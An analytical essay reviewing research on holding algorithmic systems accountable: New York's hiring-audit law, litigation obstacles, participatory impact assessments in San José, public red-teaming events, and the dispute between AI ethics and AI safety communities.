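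One practitioner called Local Law 144 "the first pancake", which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others. The law has created a market for auditors and made some information public for the first time. One auditor said the work had led clients to document their AI systems in one place and think about how to use them responsibly. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York. The researchers think the law is most likely to do good in this way, by making companies consider what their software does and whether they need it. Using fewer tools would not necessarily reduce discrimination, though, because no law makes employers publish the same figures for human recruiters.

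An employer can exempt itself from the law merely by describing its hiring process differently, and nobody outside can check. There are still reasonable arguments for letting employers decide whether the law applies to them. Regulators commonly give companies this discretion, since no agency can inspect every software purchase. A ranking that a recruiter barely looks at also affects applicants less than one that decides the outcome, and exempting it gives employers a reason to rely less on machines. The discretion would be easier to accept if employers had to declare which tools they use and why they consider them exempt.

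Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also recommend a central public collection of audits and a minimum permissible ratio. The collection seems the easiest of these proposals to justify, because it would cost little and let researchers follow the results over time. A minimum ratio would give the law some force, but it would also give auditors and their clients a reason to manipulate the results.

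### The public as a third party

Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue over a violation. They can complain to DCWP, but if it does nothing, they have no obvious next step. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) had set out to solve this problem in *A relationship and not a thing*. The final version appeared in 2023 as *Taking Algorithms to Courts*.

In Bovens's account, an actor answers to a forum. Metcalf and his co-authors add a third party, the public, to whom the forum must answer. They do so because a regulator that deals only with developers depends on them for information and gradually adopts their priorities, a process called legal endogeneity. Following the philosopher John Dewey, they use "public" to mean people who come together because the same problem affects them. In the United States, such people would usually hold the regulator to account through the courts.

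Environmental law is again the model. Opponents of a project usually sue the agency that accepted an inadequate assessment rather than the developer. Communities living near polluting sites used such lawsuits, together with public pressure, to get environmental racism onto the agenda, and a president eventually ordered agencies to take environmental justice into account. The communities did not have to win every case, because litigation also brought groups together and produced new evidence. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway has made such lawsuits harder to win.

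The state Comptroller's review of DCWP suggests that institutions other than courts can make a forum answer for its work. The Comptroller questioned the city regulator using lists compiled by university researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, and the regulator promised changes. But the Comptroller could not make it investigate the 17 potential violations, whereas a court can issue orders.

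### Why lawsuits fail

A plaintiff first needs documents written by the company that built the system, and that company decides who sees them. The company may also prefer not to investigate the system, because it can be liable if it knows of a danger and ignores it. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video creators alleged that YouTube's filters had restricted their videos because of race. They pointed out that Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, had complained about the company's "biased filtering and blocking tools". The court said it could not know whether YouTube used the same tools.

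Metcalf and colleagues say the plaintiffs in the case lost standing, the right to have a court hear their claim, because documentation was missing. Their own account only partly supports this. The court found no evidence of intentional discrimination, and internal documents might have supplied some. But it rejected the free speech claim because YouTube is not part of the state, and no document would have changed that.

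Standing is an obstacle in other cases. A plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. Fear of future harm is not enough, and neither is a procedural violation that caused no concrete injury. Robert Williams could demand changes to Detroit's use of facial recognition because the police had wrongly arrested him. Someone who only expected the system to misidentify people like him would have struggled to bring the case.

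A rejected job applicant has a better claim to a concrete injury, since losing the chance of a job is a material loss, but it is hard for her to find out that a program caused it. Metcalf and his co-authors hope that a law requiring impact assessments would help by giving people procedural rights to enforce. Those rights would be limited by the rule that a breach of procedure alone is not a concrete injury, so a plaintiff would still have to show how the inadequate assessment had harmed her.

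If the case goes ahead, the plaintiff needs an expert. Federal judges decide whether to admit expert evidence by asking whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it is wrong, and whether the field generally accepts it. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the effects of algorithmic systems, as they did over the child-abuse screening tool in Allegheny County, so a defendant can easily argue that no method is generally accepted. The same standard can also protect people from algorithms. In one murder case, prosecutors withdrew evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunshots with microphones, apparently because they feared a judge would rule it unreliable.

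Better access to documents changes what people can achieve in court. In Europe, where data protection law gives people rights to information about automated decisions, drivers sued Uber and its competitor Ola and won access to data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions. To obtain similar access elsewhere, Metcalf and colleagues recommend a public right to read impact assessments and access for independent researchers.

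### The iTutorGroup settlement

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias in 2023. iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. The case avoided most of the obstacles Metcalf and his co-authors describe. A federal agency brought it, so no individual applicant had to establish standing, and showing bias in a rule that rejects everyone above a certain age takes little statistical interpretation. The settlement ended the case without a ruling on how to prove subtler bias.

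Local Law 144 would probably not have exposed this system. The audits it requires cover race and sex but not age, and its definition of a covered tool excludes programs whose makers set the criteria by hand. A tool that ranks older applicants a little lower would be harder to challenge in court, because the plaintiff would need the vendor's data and an expert whose methods the judge accepted.

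## Who decides what counts as an AI harm

A lawsuit can begin only after a system has hurt someone, and a bias audit covers only the groups and figures that the law specifies. In May 2023 Metcalf founded the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab at Data & Society to work out how organisations could ask people about a system before using it on them. Meg Young now leads the lab, which has run pilots with the city of San José, a South African project on gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco.

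Data & Society has published the lab's method as a guide, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026). The institute produced it with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, mainly for city employees who have no large technical team.

### The lab's method

The organisation first chooses whom to invite. In the Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Outreach Plan*, staff list groups that have little say in their technology decisions, then look up whether similar systems have worked badly for particular people. Research on computer vision, for example, has found lower accuracy for Black people and wheelchair users. Staff pick at least three groups and approach organisations that already represent them, preferably ones with full-time staff and an interest in policy.

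The lab illustrates the need for this with a health insurance program that used patients' past costs to estimate their medical risk. Black patients were sicker than white patients whose care had cost the same, so the program underestimated their needs. The lab suggests that patients' groups would probably have raised the right questions if the insurer had explained the program to them first. Perhaps they would have, but researchers found the bias by analysing patients' records, and a patient could not have found it by looking only at her own.

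Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI, followed by a session on the system itself. The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab's *Session 2 Run of Show* gives city staff five to seven minutes to explain what the system is for, how it works and where it will be. A facilitator asks for first reactions, then spends 15 minutes each on people's hopes, concerns and expectations. The discussion of expectations includes who should have access to the data and how long the city should keep it.

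The organisers take notes and, ideally, record the discussion. They look for the main questions, concerns and personal experiences, which become priorities for measurement. They then take their analysis back to the groups in a final session. But the toolkit's list of resources covers only two sessions per partner organisation, so a busy agency could easily skip the last one.

Finally, the organisation writes a report. Data & Society recommends publishing it and sharing it with the participants, but the guide is voluntary, and an agency can do neither and leave the system unchanged. The process is affordable, since the main costs are staff time, interpreters, childcare and gift cards. Data & Society acknowledges in *Start Here*, its introduction to the method, that the process does not quantify a system's effects, so a city can learn which harms people fear but not how often they happen.

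### Tents and potholes in San José

In July 2023 San José's city council told staff to evaluate whether cameras could automate enforcement of the city's 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, drove it periodically through one council district, and gave the images to companies. The companies trained their software on them to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

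The lab was already consulting residents when *The Guardian* put the story on its front page in 2024. Young and Kneese (2025) recount in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to punish people rather than help them find housing. They wanted to know whether it was for enforcement, public safety or connecting people with services. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

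After the article appeared, the city dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and turned to road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese, whose lab ran the assessment, acknowledge that the newspaper raised many of the same concerns as the residents but was more successful in getting the city to respond. One case isn't enough to tell whether the city would have made the same change at the end of the pilot anyway.

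There is also some doubt about whose concerns the lab heard. It spoke mainly to residents working for immigrant rights, while the city contacted organisations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not mention hearing directly from anyone who lived in a vehicle.

The assessment could not settle what the cameras may look for in future. The pilot detected potholes with 97% accuracy, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But accuracy was not the residents' main objection, since a program that found every tent would have worried them more than one that missed half. The city has also asked residents about the list of objects to detect, Arias writes for the nonprofit US Ignite, but nothing in the assessment would stop a later council from adding tents again.

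Young and Kneese recommend that future teams report directly to senior officials, hold some sessions in public and work with journalists. They recognise that working with journalists could damage relations with the organisation, which assessors depend on for access. City staff told them that early consultation can help prevent a public backlash, and *Start Here* lists "PR Emergency" among the occasions for using the method. Fear of bad publicity is a useful motive, but it helps residents only when the organisation expects somebody to complain publicly.

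In Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024), the lab's researchers had raised similar doubts about their own position. They asked whether they were reducing harm or inadvertently approving harmful systems, and said they often had no final say. One product changed dramatically twenty minutes before their first workshop. But some partners said the researchers' presence let them slow a project down or say no to it.

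Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, which summarises all three pilots, reports that people needed no expertise in AI to challenge a system's purpose. They identified risks such as retraumatising survivors of violence and making users dependent on a wellness chatbot. Data & Society says technical audits alone would miss these risks, which is plausible because auditors usually take a system's purpose as given. However, the summary does not compare the pilot sessions with an actual audit.

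### Public tests of generative AI

San José's residents could comment while the city was still deciding what its system was for, but members of the public who test generative AI (software that produces text, images or other media) usually see it only after a company has built it. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) examines this public testing, drawing on interviews with 26 people and observations of three public events. Metcalf was one of its seven authors.

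Singh and colleagues found that most red-teaming exercises, in which people try to make a model misbehave, follow the same steps. Organisers gather a group, give it access to a model, ask it to elicit bad behaviour, and analyse the results so that the developer can fix the model or test later models. The public can therefore find faults in a finished product but has no say in whether or how a company builds it.

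Singh and colleagues recommend that red teams also examine the organisation behind a model and the society in which people use it. Military and security red teams already do something similar, because serious failures often grow out of an organisation's normal routines. The researchers also call for a public discussion of how safe people can reasonably expect these systems to be, starting from everyday experiences of harm.

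*Experimental Publics*, an essay by Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin for the Knight First Amendment Institute, draws on 28 interviews to examine the public's role. They distinguish two uses of public feedback. Instrumental feedback helps a developer improve a system, for example by turning people's complaints into a dataset or a rate of rule violations. Deliberative feedback helps people discuss what they want from the technology and how to hold its makers accountable. They treat the two as complementary.

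Adversarial Nibbler, a challenge that crowdsourced failures of image generators, was mostly instrumental. An event in the Greenwood district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, was mostly deliberative. It combined testing with discussion of how AI might be used in Black communities. The large public test at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023 had elements of both.

Participants had mixed feelings about these events. A community college student liked the idea of changing who has power over AI, but suspected that the companies were "just harvesting data". Someone who attended the Greenwood event thought it was too advanced for most of the room and compared it to giving caviar to a baby. An organiser of another event doubted that the public wanted to know the details, and said people "just want to be protected".

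The interviews show what organisers and participants hope to achieve, but cannot show whether public testing makes models safer. Even people in the industry may not know. One practitioner said of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on chatbots that "we don't know how that translates into model retraining". *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) similarly describes how little the public knows about the way companies do red-teaming, even though developers cite it as proof of their responsibility and regulators rely on it.

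*Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* is more hostile, arguing that companies invite contributions in a form they can easily use and leave out dissent and debate, which makes contributing itself a kind of capture. This seems too sweeping, because a participant can help a company and still learn something worth telling a journalist or a legislator. But neither kind of feedback amounts to accountability in Bovens's sense unless the developer has to answer it.

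### What computer scientists can say

Metcalf has also argued that the AI industry influences which harms researchers study. In April 2024, he and Jenna Burrell, an affiliate of Data & Society, edited an issue of the journal *First Monday* called *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. In their *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024), they argue that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer science publications can say. They describe shaping debate about the industry as a form of power that computer scientists cannot name in their own journals.

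Their evidence came partly from rejected papers. In Hendrix's interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), Metcalf said the editors had asked contributors for their earlier peer reviews. In many of these, reviewers objected that a paper named power, was too negative about the research community or generalised too much. The contributors then reviewed one another's work.

This is suggestive, but a collection of papers that had trouble getting published will contain complaints about reviewers. Finding out whether reviewers are harsher on criticism of the industry would require comparing these papers with others of similar quality. The charge of generalising may sometimes have been fair. Computer scientists also honour some critical work. *Null Compliance* won a best-paper prize at a computing conference that same year, although its target was a hiring law rather than the leading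 AI companies.

The argument applies most directly to AI safety research, much of which aims to prevent catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Metcalf told Hendrix that nonprofits linked to effective altruism and longtermism were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. He saw the fellowships as part of a deliberate effort to draw scientists and policy staff into one ideology at the expense of other views. He expected the future of AI to be "much more mundane", limited by business practices and market needs, and wanted governments to fund research on AI's social effects.

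Other contributors made stronger claims or relied on different evidence. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies they call TESCREAL, which includes transhumanism and longtermism and which they connected to eugenics. Torres told Hendrix that the leading AI companies had emerged directly from this movement. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety as a close-knit community with shared methods and funders. Burrell argued that automated decisions threaten people's self-determination even when they are fair. In the interview, Metcalf adopted the TESCREAL label and many of the criticisms, but the historical argument comes from Gebru and Torres.

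*Whose Safety?* (2026) continues the dispute, drawing on both papers in an argument about anti-Black racism. It adds that the AI safety field's way of calculating catastrophic harm has shaped the risk policies of leading developers. If so, who funds safety research matters in practice, because those policies determine which dangers a company tests for.

### Tech power and democracy

Metcalf and Young (2025) turned to government in *Tech Power and the Crisis of Democracy*, their June introduction to a series of essays by other writers. They argued that a few technology billionaires were using systems they own to impose untested, anti-democratic ideas on everyone else, and that the second Trump administration valued AI mainly as a way to consolidate power. In their view, even a broken AI system is useful to officials because it lets them claim to be fixing government while they dismantle public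 services.

The harm here is that citizens become less able to exercise their rights. It is hard to measure in an impact assessment, and hard to take to court because it affects nearly everyone a little. Metcalf and Young also describe more specific dangers, such as the exposure of medical, tax and domestic violence records.

The essay is an opinion piece and does not prove its claims about motive. Metcalf and Young admit that outsiders can only begin to work out what the people in power want, yet they conclude that reforming government technology was at best a secondary aim. They also repeat commentators' suggestion that a chatbot had designed Trump's tariffs. Their argument depends less than it seems to on their attack on the "myth" of AI's limitless potential. A program that could do civil servants' jobs well would also concentrate power, because a government would need fewer people who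 might refuse an unlawful order.

### The case for worrying about catastrophe

In 2023 many industry leaders and academics signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who became prominent in mainstream computer science long before effective altruists took an interest in the field. Safety researchers argue that companies are trying to build systems more capable than people without a reliable way to control them. People can find that alarming without wanting to colonise space, and the argument's origins do not show that it is wrong.

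Metcalf told Hendrix that for believers in TESCREAL, "existential risk is humans continuing to exist". Torres said, more carefully, that some of them would count a failure to transform humanity as an existential catastrophe. The criticism may be fair of certain transhumanists, but it does not describe researchers who simply want to keep people alive.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sets out the main disagreement between AI safety and AI ethics. Critics of AI safety say it diverts money, talent and attention from harms that marginalised people already suffer. From an engineering perspective, AI ethics recommendations can be too broad to build into a system. The paper concludes that the two fields complement each other, since both try to make models easier to understand and supervise. They may still compete for funding, but Metcalf's figure for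 congressional fellowships covers only one side's spending and doesn't show that the other side received less as a result.

Local participation would be of limited use against the catastrophes that safety researchers fear. Residents can say whether they want a chatbot in a women's shelter, but they cannot find out in a 90-minute session whether the model behind it would help someone attack a power grid. Metcalf acknowledged part of the difficulty in the interview, saying that good participatory research depends on particular places and communities, while developers offer one large model to everyone. He said his paper on the subject had no solution.

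### When a developer lets specialists in

Specialists can investigate these questions if a developer gives them access. But a company could give an independent evaluator its internal data, then black out the most informative evidence in the evaluator's critical report before it is published, because that evidence might help competitors.

Bovens would probably count this as accountability, because a forum outside the company has questioned and judged it and may embarrass it. It would still not meet the stricter standard in Metcalf's 2021 work, since the evaluator could criticise the company but not make it change anything.

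An evaluator that saw all the evidence before publication could still reach a judgement, but other people could not check that judgement if some of the evidence was left out of the published version. In Metcalf's later account, a forum must itself answer to the public. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. Financial auditors also see records that investors do not, but a regulator can inspect the auditors' work. A public body with access to the full evidence could check an AI evaluator's work in the same way without revealing anything to competitors.

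Specialists are best placed to measure what a model can do, but deciding how much danger is acceptable also requires judging what risks other people should have to bear. If a developer's own risk policy sets the only limit, the developer makes that judgement.
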